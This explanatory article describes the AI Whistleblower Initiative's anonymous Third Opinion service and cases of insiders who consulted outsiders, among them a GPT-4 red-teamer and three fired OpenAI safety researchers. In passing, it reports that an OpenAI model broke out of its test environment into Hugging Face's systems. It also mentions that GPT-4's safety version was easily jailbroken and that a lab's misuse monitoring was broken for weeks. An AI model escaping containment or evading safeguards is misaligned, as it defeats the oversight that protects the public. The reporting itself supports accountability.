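# Confidential advice for AI company insiders who are unsure whether to report a concern

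## Why AI insiders seek advice before deciding to report

Pre-disclosure advice helps a person inside an organisation judge a concern before deciding whether to report it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it serves people who work at or for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These people may notice that a team has skipped a test or ignored a warning, but not know whether it matters. A few services let them ask outside experts without naming themselves or their employer. The best documented is Third Opinion, launched in December 2024 by a small Berlin non-profit now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

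### Insiders and the ways they speak up

An insider is anyone with inside knowledge of an AI developer's work, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside tester. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, estimated the core group at a few thousand people worldwide. Many more people know about part of the work, including staff at firms that evaluate models, suppliers' employees and workers who label training data. Koch guessed that the most serious cases might number only in the dozens.

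Disclosure means passing on information about a concern. An internal disclosure goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. An external disclosure goes to a regulator, and a public one goes to the press or directly to the public. Most insiders raise their concern internally first, although many people associate the word "whistleblowing" with leaks to newspapers. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator that pays for useful tips. About 75% of the people who received an award from it in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. This figure covers only finance and only whistleblowers who received awards, but the few known cases in technology follow the same pattern. In 2026 AIWI published a collection with six named insiders from AI and big tech, all of whom tried internal channels before going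 outside. It also covers 16 anonymous disclosures through journalists. The collection can't include concerns that companies settled quietly, so it doesn't show how often internal disclosure works.

Insiders often take the first step toward whistleblowing without realizing it, when their manager doesn't share their concern and they raise it one level up. Former AI whistleblowers told Koch's team that this had seemed a normal part of work, and that they hadn't thought of themselves as whistleblowers at the time. But a manager who resents it can already retaliate, for instance with a poor performance review.

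Speaking publicly can be very expensive for an insider. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Mills (September 2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon had given up equity to leave Anthropic, and quoted Coxon's warning that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

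### The bind that confidentiality creates

Nearly everything an insider might want to ask about is confidential, meaning that the insider has agreed by contract not to share it. Some of it is also a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method for training a model may well be both, but a decision to shorten safety testing may be confidential without being a trade secret. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

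Such agreements restrict insiders long before they consider calling a regulator. To find out whether a concern is serious, an insider has to describe it to somebody who knows more, and the description may itself break the contract. *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), OAISIS's press release for the service, warned that even asking friends or approaching an expert directly can be unsafe. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch and two co-authors, suggests that the risk remains. It discusses OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, a charge the three dispute.

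### Why a concern is hard to judge

Koch argued that the path forward is fairly easy if something is plainly illegal. It is harder in grey zones, and AI has many of them. One is internal deployment, a company's use of its own models in-house, often before release. Outsiders cannot see it, and in 2025 there was no settled view of what was acceptable. Koch also mentioned a frontier company whose monitoring for misuse stayed broken for three to four weeks after a major release. Koch thought this roughly tolerable with the models of the day but much less so with later ones, so an engineer deciding whether such a failure is a scandal or an ordinary outage has to judge the models' capabilities, with no rule to look up.

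Insiders' concerns can vary widely. *Third Opinion*, AIWI's web page describing the service, gives as a "small" example that nobody follows up on the concerns of red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. Its "large" example is a company making massive progress in automating machine-learning research without internal oversight or any thought of informing the public.

Neither of these necessarily breaks a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with a real incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An employee who had seen this coming would have had a serious danger to report but quite possibly no offence, and it is unclear whether US law would have protected the warning. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025),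 by the legal research group LawAI, had already asked California's advisers to refer explicitly to disclosures that deserve protection even where nobody has broken the law.

Insiders also have to decide whom to ask. Koch asked listeners to imagine an interpretability researcher, someone who studies how a model works on the inside, who is confused by a result and has to explain it to a state attorney general. Lawyers can keep a conversation confidential, but insiders told AIWI they doubted a lawyer would understand the problem either.

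Colleagues understand the concern, but they share the insider's employer and its interests, and the manager who hears the concern may be the one who made the decision. A formal channel may be no more neutral. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Because of secrecy between teams, an insider who sees one piece of a project may also not know that another group is already dealing with the problem. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, had this experience as an outside tester of GPT-4 in 2022. OpenAI staff would not answer questions about safety measures, and he later concluded that the company had better answers than it had been willing to give.

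Seniority does not seem to remove the doubt. A fairly senior person in a safety role at a frontier company told AIWI that the difficulty of judging a risk's severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated this barrier lower. Koch wondered whether they work on more concrete problems, but said the pattern might come from a small sample.

### What insiders told AIWI in 2025

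AIWI tried to measure some of this with an anonymous survey that collected no names or contact details. It made a separate link for each AI company, shared the links through its network and directly with individuals, and later added a public call for responses. The survey was still open when Koch described the results in August 2025, and Koch gave no sample size.

About half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. None was confident that government would understand a report or act on it. Over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it.

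The missing sample size matters most for the unanimous answer. If 20 people responded and none were confident in government, up to about 14% of all insiders could still be confident (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). With 100 respondents, the limit would be about 3%. Both figures assume a random sample, but this one wasn't random. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may well be warier of institutions than colleagues who don't.

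The finding on support organisations looks more reliable because selection bias should work against it. Insiders within reach of AIWI's network should know more about such help than the average employee, yet hardly any could name a source of it. The finding also fits AIWI's statement on its website that most insiders seek support far too late.

One answer may be out of date, because respondents in the summer of 2025 had no channel comparable to the secure tool for reporting AI concerns that the EU launched that November. In *Karl Koch*, a profile by the business-school alliance CEMS, Koch described the tool as staffed with experts and open to insiders from abroad. AIWI has since begun a second survey with Coventry University, covering staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey includes questions about industry details that outsiders would probably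 get wrong. AIWI plans to publish a report.

### How Third Opinion came about

Koch had done volunteer research at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre, then worked as a management consultant and started a software business. Koch became interested in whistleblowing around mid-2023 through a problem about races between companies. Companies that compete over many rounds might agree to go slower and more safely, but only if each can believe what the others say about their speed and precautions. Those claims are easier to check when insiders can speak. Koch at first thought the idea premature, but the struggle over OpenAI's board in late 2023 and the disputes over its treatment of departing staff in 2024 changed Koch's mind.

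A research phase started in early 2024. Published counts of the people consulted differ, partly because they count different things:

- At the launch in December 2024 the founders spoke of over 50 individuals in the field, in conversations over roughly a year.
- In the 2025 interview Koch said "well over 100" for the year 2024, this time adding governance researchers and company insiders together.
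- When Labenz turned this into a hundred insiders, Koch corrected it to 170 governance researchers, plus some insiders.

The first two figures are minimums for much the same period, so they do not strictly conflict. None of the three shows how many insiders took part, which is the number one would want for a service built around insiders' needs. The largest count is of people who study AI governance, most of whom may never have had to decide whether to report a concern.

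In these talks, the team repeatedly heard the question of how to get an expert opinion on something worrying without revealing confidential information or making a disclosure. It designed Third Opinion around that question with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers, whom Koch did not name in the interview. The insider sends in a question anonymously, the staff find independent experts, and the answers come back the same way. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer who had spoken up about the industry's non-disparagement clauses, endorsed the service in the press release of 12 December 2024.

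The organisation was then called OAISIS, and Koch ran it with his co-founder, Maximilian Nebl. It announced its present name, AIWI, on 25 July 2025. By its own description, AIWI remains a project hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., a registered German association. The association dates from 2006 and, according to its *About us* page, supports whistleblowers in individual cases and works for better legal protection in Germany. AIWI states that Third Opinion does not itself provide whistleblowing support and exists only to help people understand whether what they see is cause for concern.

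### Two ways to be wrong

One mistake an unsure insider can make is to report something that turns out to be harmless. The insider loses standing and perhaps the job, and may face a legal claim if the report broke a contract. The company loses reputation and perhaps secrets, especially if the matter has reached the press. The next person to speak up finds a more sceptical audience. AIWI compares this to the fable of the boy who cried wolf and says that avoiding such cases is one of the interests it shares with the companies. One respondent to its survey was afraid of turning minor issues into major crises.

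The second mistake is to stay silent about a real danger. The public bears most of the harm and never learns that an insider could have reported the danger. The company may also suffer if the problem later causes an accident. The insider keeps their salary, shares and colleagues, though not knowing whether the concern was justified may be a strain.

This split tilts the decision towards silence, even for people who are right, since Kokotajlo risked a fortune over an objection that OpenAI ended up accepting. Legal protection and money for legal costs might change that. Advice cannot, but it can improve the judgement itself. A general appeal to speak up would catch more dangers but raise more false alarms, and an appeal for caution would do the reverse. An informed outside opinion could in principle reduce both errors, but only if the experts' answers separate the serious cases from the harmless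 ones. A mistaken reassurance would leave the insider silent and, worse, no longer in doubt. AIWI does not guarantee that its experts' assessments are correct.

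## What happened to insiders who consulted outsiders on their own

Many insiders don't need a service to find an expert, because they already know one. People move between frontier companies and outside safety groups, and they keep talking after they change jobs. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, draws on Buck's frequent conversations with company researchers. Those he knows through AI safety usually share only what their employer would approve of. Others occasionally volunteer what looks like important proprietary information.

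Buck guesses that a job inside one company would provide about as much extra information as hearing all the public news and rumours 2.5 months early. This is one well-connected person's estimate, though company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. If it is roughly right, some outside experts know enough to give a useful opinion. But the arrangement depends on each insider's own judgment of what the employer would approve of, and the employer may disagree.

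### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4, 2022

Labenz got early access to GPT-4 as a customer. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI, and OpenAI valued its feedback enough to let it preview the model. Labenz told the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2023 that the events that ended his involvement began around October 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. He asked whether OpenAI had a safety review, and he only had to ask to join its red team.

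He said on The Cognitive Revolution that about two dozen testers shared a chat channel and received little guidance and no feedback on their reports. The first model they tested had no safety measures. OpenAI then supplied a version labelled "safety" and told the testers to expect it to refuse anything in the company's content moderation categories, but they got past its safeguards with very little effort.

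Labenz worried about the trend more than about GPT-4 itself, which he did not think would be very dangerous. The model was a huge improvement on GPT-3.5, and he could see no matching progress in controlling it. His contacts at OpenAI thanked the testers for their reports but told them nothing. He didn't think of going to a regulator. He considered going to the press, but feared that a story would attract more investment and speed up AI development.

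So Labenz described what he was seeing to friends in AI safety and asked whether it seemed like a big deal. They found it concerning, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board, since a non-profit controlled the company and the board existed for such cases. Labenz told his contacts at the company that he would do this, and they barely reacted. The board member he met had apparently not tried GPT-4, but was confident of getting access by asking. This alarmed Labenz because it suggested that the board was not following the model closely.

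OpenAI dropped him from the programme almost immediately. The reason it gave was that he had talked to people outside the company, which he had not hidden. He knew the company didn't want him to talk, but it is less clear whether he had broken an agreement. OpenAI had not asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement when he joined, and there was some debate about whether one bound him anyway.

Labenz had begun helping METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and after his dismissal he asked whether OpenAI would try to stop that too. He recalled being told that OpenAI couldn't control whom METR worked with but would take it into consideration. He understood this as a threat to METR's access.

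This account comes entirely from Labenz, who has since supported AIWI with donations and volunteer work. He is not certain that OpenAI retaliated. When he introduced the 2025 episode, he said OpenAI had dismissed him for going to the board, but later in the same conversation he said its stated reason was that he had talked to people outside the company. The dismissal came soon after the board meeting, so the timing fits either explanation.

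Labenz later came to think better of OpenAI's safety work and ranked its leaders among the most thoughtful in the industry, according to the summary in *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

### What an outside expert could have told Labenz

Part of Labenz's worry was about general practice, which an expert could have addressed without inside knowledge of OpenAI. The expert could have told him whether early safety versions often fail this badly, and whether two dozen testers without feedback were too few for a model of that kind. The expert could also have told him who had the authority to act, as his friends did when they pointed him to the board.

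No outsider could have told Labenz what else OpenAI was doing about safety. Buck and Anders think outsiders generally find it hard to assess how a company works internally and how its people would react to evidence of a problem. But a careful expert might have noticed that the testers' view was a poor guide, because Labenz would have seen much the same thing whether OpenAI was neglecting safety or was working on it without telling the testers. He could then have asked the board what safety work existed, rather than inferring from OpenAI's silence that there was little.

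The size of the jump in capability was harder still. It was central to Labenz's concern, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about it. Buck and Anders count GPT-4 among the few big cases in which insiders were far ahead of outsiders, since OpenAI finished the main phase of training about seven months before release. An expert would have had to learn about the model to judge whether its safety measures were falling behind, and its existence was probably among the most sensitive things Labenz knew.

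Labenz thinks consulting his friends served OpenAI's interests. If he had decided alone, he might have gone to the press, which he now believes would have been wrong. Nobody can test what he would have done, but it's a plausible example of outside advice making a disclosure more measured. OpenAI nevertheless gave the consultation as its reason for removing him.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

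OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers. Koch and Labenz both link the firing to security concerns that Aschenbrenner had taken to the board, so this case too has two competing explanations.

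The dismissals of 2026 are better documented, though the most important facts remain private. All three researchers worked on safety at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, formerly at Anthropic, studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Mikita Balesni, who had been a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, worked on the same problem. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

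After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article described a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI reportedly suspected a leak and began looking for the source.

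This account of what happened next is from Free Press Journal's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, except where noted. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that OpenAI found this setting switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal attributes such chats to only some of the three. OpenAI suspected all three of passing on details of its model designs and fired them on 1 October.

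OpenAI may have been especially nervous about leaks. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

#### OpenAI's account

On the day of the firings, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October OpenAI denied retaliating against them, stating that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

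OpenAI has not publicly said what information it meant or who received it. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

#### The researchers' account

The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Together with their posts on social media, it gives a different reason for each dismissal:

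- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as Koch and two co-authors quote him. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and top executives knew about this, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
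- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, according to the letter, and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source for The Information and argue that the article damaged their own efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor. The letter does not mention their phones, Signal or Greenblatt.

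#### What is known and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of information as its reason. Korbak and Balesni also clearly spoke often to outside safety groups. The account of the phones comes from press reports. It is not known whether the researchers gave away anything important. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but that could cover anything from a trivial detail to a valuable secret.

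The main dispute is about the rules, which OpenAI says were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, the company was still writing policies for it, and they followed the norms of the time. Both could be partly right, because a written policy may have forbidden something that managers had tolerated for years. An employee could then break the policy while behaving like everyone else.

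OpenAI's charge concerns "sensitive" information, while the researchers say they never gave outsiders "confidential" information. Balesni says he removed sensitive details, which means he had to judge, at least in part, which details were sensitive. An insider who rewords a question for an outside expert makes the same judgement, and the employer may disagree with it.

#### Responses to the firings

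Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude from the firings that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired too. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks before the firings.

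On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. Constantin reported that the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

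As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any reply from OpenAI. Calling the three "whistleblowers" may not help them legally. Charlie Bullock of LawAI withheld judgement on the firings but wrote, in a post Nolan quoted, that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups.

### What exposed the insiders

No public evidence shows that the three researchers asked anyone whether to report a concern. Korbak and Balesni say they were talking to outsiders as part of their jobs. The three researchers' case is therefore weaker evidence than Labenz's about the risks of seeking advice, but it shows how an employer can discover private contact with an expert and respond to it. An intermediary that passes on questions anonymously would remove only some of the ways these insiders were exposed.

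| Source of exposure | Labenz, 2022 | OpenAI researchers, 2026 | With an anonymous intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known contact | Friends in AI safety, whom he mentioned to OpenAI | Greenblatt, METR and other safety groups | The expert doesn't know who is asking, but older contacts remain |
| Personal device | Played no reported part | Signal chats on their phones, according to press reports | No chat with a named expert, but the device may hold other traces |
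| Unapproved channel | OpenAI's stated ground | Central to OpenAI's charge | Remains |
| Content | No known objection to a particular fact | Undisclosed, possibly including model designs | Remains |

An intermediary helps most when the risk is that someone will discover the insider's contact with an expert. If the expert never learns who asked, the insider can't be identified from what the expert remembers or from records on the expert's phone. But an insider with many friends at safety groups may still come under suspicion, because a company looking for a leak can start with the people known to have such friends, however the information got out.

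Third Opinion only partly protects insiders whose phones are inspected. They reach it through the Tor browser, which hides who is connecting to a site, so the phone need not contain a chat with a named person, but it may still contain the browser or some notes. In 2026 the disappearing messages seem to have looked suspicious, and deleting them may have destroyed evidence that the conversations were harmless. Employees also have little room to refuse when their company asks to see a phone or asks directly whether they have consulted anyone. Labenz was open about having consulted others and lost his place.

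Using an intermediary does not mean the company has approved the channel. OpenAI accused the three researchers of handling information outside company procedures, and it could make the same accusation about a question sent to Berlin if the question contained sensitive information. The employer could solve this by allowing staff to consult outside experts within stated limits, much as the three requested.

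Even if the channel is perfectly anonymous, the content of a question can give an insider away, because a reader may be able to work out who could have asked it. If Labenz had asked anonymously about a tester who had easily broken the safety version of an unreleased model, someone at OpenAI who saw the question would have thought of the two dozen people on the red team. Labenz estimates that he did about 20% of all the testing, so his name would have come up early. In 2026, OpenAI's search reportedly also began with the contents of a published article, before anyone looked at a phone.

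Anonymity also limits how much an adviser can help. Labenz's friends knew him, so they could judge how reliable he was and ask for more detail. They also helped him get in touch with the board member. An expert who doesn't know who is asking can do little of this. An intermediary would not have helped Korbak, who couldn't have served as METR's contact anonymously, or Wang, whose stated offence involved no outsider. One might have helped Labenz, because OpenAI would have had no conversations with friends to cite. But he would still have had to give his name when he went to the board, and OpenAI might have dropped him for that instead.

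## How Third Opinion carries a question to experts and back

Third Opinion puts AIWI's staff between the insider and the experts, so that the experts never learn who is asking. AIWI's page about the service has the fullest description of the procedure and dates from August 2025. In July 2026, AIWI's home page, *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, still offered the service and described the same steps more briefly. The main difference is that AIWI now presents Third Opinion as the first stage of a longer path that can lead to lawyers and help with legal costs.

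AIWI explains the procedure with an invented employee, Tom, who works at Omega AI Labs. Omega runs evals, which are tests of its models, but doesn't publish them. Tom thinks this may not be good enough for a company of Omega's size, but he wonders whether he is overreacting. He also doesn't want to tell outsiders that Omega intends to work this way.

### Checking that a question fits

AIWI asks insiders to go through four questions before they submit anything. The answer to each should be yes:

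- Is the question about developing or deploying frontier AI models?
- Is there an underlying concern that the insider's organisation may be acting against the public interest, or may do so later?
- Is that concern still unknown to the public?
- Is the insider worried about contacting suitable experts directly?

Tom seems to qualify. Anyone can see that Omega publishes no evals, but only insiders know that it intends to keep publishing none. He also knows of two independent researchers who work on this topic. He could write to them directly, but they would then know that someone at Omega was worried.

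The second condition doesn't require the company to have broken a law, so it also covers grey zones. The fourth excludes people who could safely ask an expert themselves. But AIWI doesn't apply the list strictly. It tells insiders who are unsure whether they qualify to submit their question anyway, and it will let them know if the question is out of scope. Lawyers and journalists can also use the service if they need a second opinion on something an insider has told them.

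AIWI asks insiders only to confirm that they are honestly looking for help and to say what type of organisation they work for. Because the service is anonymous, AIWI can't verify their answers. A company's security staff could pose as worried employees. They would get some general expert opinions and see how the service works, but they wouldn't see anyone else's question.

### Submitting the question

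Insiders submit questions through GlobaLeaks, free software that newsrooms and non-profits use to receive anonymous reports. AIWI runs its own copy on dedicated servers in Germany with encrypted disks. Insiders can reach it only through the Tor network, which passes each connection through a chain of volunteers' computers. The system stores no email addresses. AIWI's staff open the questions on computers that keep risky tasks separate from trusted ones.

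Tom installs the Brave browser on his own computer, opens a window that connects through Tor, and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The system gives him a code for logging back in, which he writes down. According to GlobaLeaks' *Application Security*, the code is 16 random digits, a format chosen because it resembles a phone number and so is easier to hide, though most phone numbers are shorter. There are 10<sup>16</sup> possible codes, so trying them all at one guess per second would take over 300 million years.

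Tom needs to keep this code safe. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the system encrypts the insider's key to the conversation with a secret derived from the code. AIWI has no address to send a replacement to, so an insider who loses the code would have to make a new submission.

Brave's help page *What is a Private Window with Tor Connectivity?* highly recommends the separate Tor Browser to anyone whose personal safety depends on staying anonymous, because Brave's Tor windows lack most of Tor Browser's privacy protections. It also warns that an employer who administers a device may be able to see which sites someone has visited.

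AIWI tells insiders not to use a work computer and suggests a public network that they don't regularly use, such as a café's. It allows a private computer if the insider considers it secure. The June 2026 version of AIWI's security guide, *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, is stricter. For anything related to whistleblowing, it rules out private devices that the owner has used for work or carries into the workplace. This would exclude many people's own phones and laptops. The reported phone searches at OpenAI suggest that the stricter rule is better.

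The guide also notes that an internet provider can see that a customer is using Tor, though not what for. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI had supplied specially secured devices to people at risk, and they are still offered in the guide. But an insider who wants one presumably has to tell AIWI where to send it.

### Refining the question in a call

AIWI asks insiders to log in every day or two after submitting a question. Tom returns after two days and finds a message from the team offering a call. The call uses anonymous calling software, and AIWI tells insiders to leave their cameras off and not to give their real names.

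During the call, Tom and the team rewrite his question. He now asks which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes evals of its models' capabilities, when it should or shouldn't publish them, and what leading labs have publicly done before. This is a threshold question, meaning one about where acceptable practice ends, and an expert can answer it without knowing the facts of the case. To answer Tom's first version, an expert would have had to guess what his lab was like or give a general yes or no. Answers to the new version should give him criteria to compare with what he knows about Omega.

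Tom and the team also discuss which experts to approach and whether he wants to know who they are. By default, AIWI doesn't tell the insider, but it can share an expert's name if the expert agrees. Insiders can refuse to share their question with anyone whose name they don't know.

The call probably reveals more about Tom than any other part of the process. AIWI's staff hear his voice and accent, and he may say something he would have deleted from a written message. AIWI's description doesn't mention disguising the voice. On the podcast, however, Koch described staff and insiders working on the question together through the anonymous tool and didn't mention a call. An insider who doesn't want to speak can therefore probably ask to do it in writing.

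### Recruiting experts and relaying their answers

AIWI usually has no experts on standby and recruits them for each question. Tom suggests the two researchers he knows of, and the team adds a third.

Experts must accept AIWI's terms before they can see the question. The terms forbid them to tell anyone about the question or the answers, or that they received the question through Third Opinion. They may let the question influence their own research and publications as long as nobody could trace this back to the service. AIWI considers a stricter rule unrealistic because a suitable expert will probably already have been working on a related question. AIWI also instructs experts never to advise an insider to break a contract.

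In the example, AIWI gathers the answers over three weeks. The experts reply a few days after receiving the question, so if those days fall within the three weeks, AIWI spends most of that period contacting experts and getting them to accept the terms. Tom also waits two days at the start, so he gets his answers after at least 23 days, plus the time it takes to arrange the call.

AIWI posts the answers in the GlobaLeaks tool, where Tom can read them and send follow-up questions, which the staff pass on to the experts. This second round should be quicker than the first because the experts have already agreed to take part. At launch, the founders also offered a Delphi round if there was enough time and everyone agreed. In a Delphi round, experts see each other's answers and can then revise their own.

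The example ends with Tom using the guidance to convince his team to change its policy. It leaves out the experts' answers, which would show an undecided insider how useful the service can be. Even with good answers, Tom still has to decide whether Omega has crossed the line the experts describe. Many respondents to AIWI's survey doubted their own ability to judge risks, so some insiders may find this last step nearly as hard as the original question. They can ask a follow-up question with more detail about their situation, but each added detail makes them easier to identify.

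### What the insider, AIWI and the experts know

| Step | Tom | AIWI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The facts of the case and his login code | His first wording and the type of organisation he works for | Nothing |
| Call | What AIWI thinks of his wording and which experts it has in mind | His voice, his suggested experts and anything else he mentions | Nothing |
| Approach to experts | The names he suggested, and others only if those experts agree | Who accepts and who declines | That AIWI wants advice, and probably on what topic |
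| Acceptance of terms | No more than before | Which experts will answer | The final wording, but not who is asking or where that person works |
| Answers and follow-ups | The answers | Everything that both sides write | Their own answers and any follow-up questions |
| After deletion | The answers, if he remembers or copied them | What staff remember, and any notes kept elsewhere | The question and their answers, but not what Tom decided |

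AIWI has to tell experts something about the subject to interest them, and it doesn't say how much it reveals before they accept the terms. Experts who decline may therefore know that somebody has raised a concern in their field, even though they never promised to keep quiet about it. This matters most in a small field, where a hint about the topic may start a rumour.

AIWI also learns more than any expert does, because its staff see the first wording of the question, which may be the most revealing. The arrangement hides the insider from the experts, but the insider still has to trust AIWI. If Tom had named Omega in his first message, AIWI would have known his employer before anyone could help him rephrase it. AIWI says it checks every question for such clues before an expert sees it.

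### Closing and deleting a case

A case ends when the insider is satisfied with the answers or, if they are still worried, when AIWI puts them in touch with an organisation that offers confidential legal help. Insiders can also stop at any point, without giving a reason, by logging in and telling the staff.

AIWI deletes all data about a question when the insider asks, or after 21 days of inactivity at the latest. GlobaLeaks overwrites deleted data, which makes it harder to recover. But the software can't erase copies that experts have received. AIWI describes the 21-day limit as applying to its own records and gives no date by which experts must delete theirs. The insider may therefore have to rely on the experts' promise of confidentiality for years.

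### What AIWI promises and what it can't

The service is free, and AIWI promises not to share a question or act on it without the insider's explicit consent. The insider also decides what to do next. "Each individual retains all the power of how to proceed," Nebl said in the 2024 press release from OAISIS, as AIWI was then called.

AIWI doesn't promise to find an expert. It is less likely to find one for new or very specialised subjects, where few people outside the companies know enough to help. It also doesn't guarantee that an expert's answer will be right.

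Third Opinion doesn't guarantee complete anonymity either. AIWI says that "100% security is never possible" and that many of the risks are on the insider's side, such as an insecure computer. There are risks on AIWI's side too. AIWI describes its tool as end-to-end encrypted, which normally means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. But according to GlobaLeaks, the server generates the encryption keys, so insiders have to trust that nobody has tampered with it when they submit a question. Regular outside security tests of the software reduce this risk but can't rule out an attack on AIWI's own copy.

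The promise about consent has an exception. AIWI says it has no legal duty to report submissions on its own initiative, but acknowledges that a court might compel it to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted. Encryption would be little help, because GlobaLeaks gives the recipients of a report their own key to it, so a court could order AIWI's staff to open the conversation. AIWI can't hand over conversations it has deleted or names it never knew, although an employer might be able to guess who asked a question from its text.

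AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, contains a similar warning about a separate AIWI service that helps insiders choose among them. Conversations with that service aren't covered by legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice from being demanded as evidence. Because these conversations could come out in later legal proceedings, AIWI asks insiders to leave out all details of their concern. Third Opinion can't ask for this, because experts need to know what the concern is about. To protect insiders, it relies on questions that would do little harm if a court or the insider's employer read them.

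### Slow answers to urgent questions

AIWI warns that answers can take several weeks and says it will try to be faster if necessary. The wait hardly matters for a concern like Tom's, since Omega's publication policy will probably be the same next month. But some of the most serious concerns are urgent. An engineer may learn on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday without finishing its safety tests. If the answers took as long as Tom's did, they would arrive more than two weeks after the release.

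Insiders sometimes have more time. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. People in their position could have consulted experts first and still raised the matter well before the breach. But an insider can't know how much time is left, which is a good reason to ask early, while the concern is still vague.

AIWI could probably save the most time by recruiting experts in advance. If a standing group had already accepted its terms, common questions about testing or release decisions might take days rather than weeks. AIWI would still need to search for experts on unusual technical questions. It would also have to maintain the group, and members might have to turn down questions from insiders at companies they had ties to.

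An insider who can't wait can skip the experts. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that people can ask AIWI directly for legal help at any stage. This is faster, but a lawyer may not be able to judge whether the technical problem is serious.

### Missed messages and the 21-day limit

AIWI has no email address or phone number for insiders, so it can't tell them when a message is waiting. It asks them to log in every one to two days at first and every three to five days while the experts are working. On Tom's schedule, this means roughly five to nine visits before he has any answers. Each visit takes a few minutes, but it is another chance to leave a trace or to use the wrong device in a hurry. An insider who stops checking can also hold up the case, for instance if the staff need them to approve a new wording.

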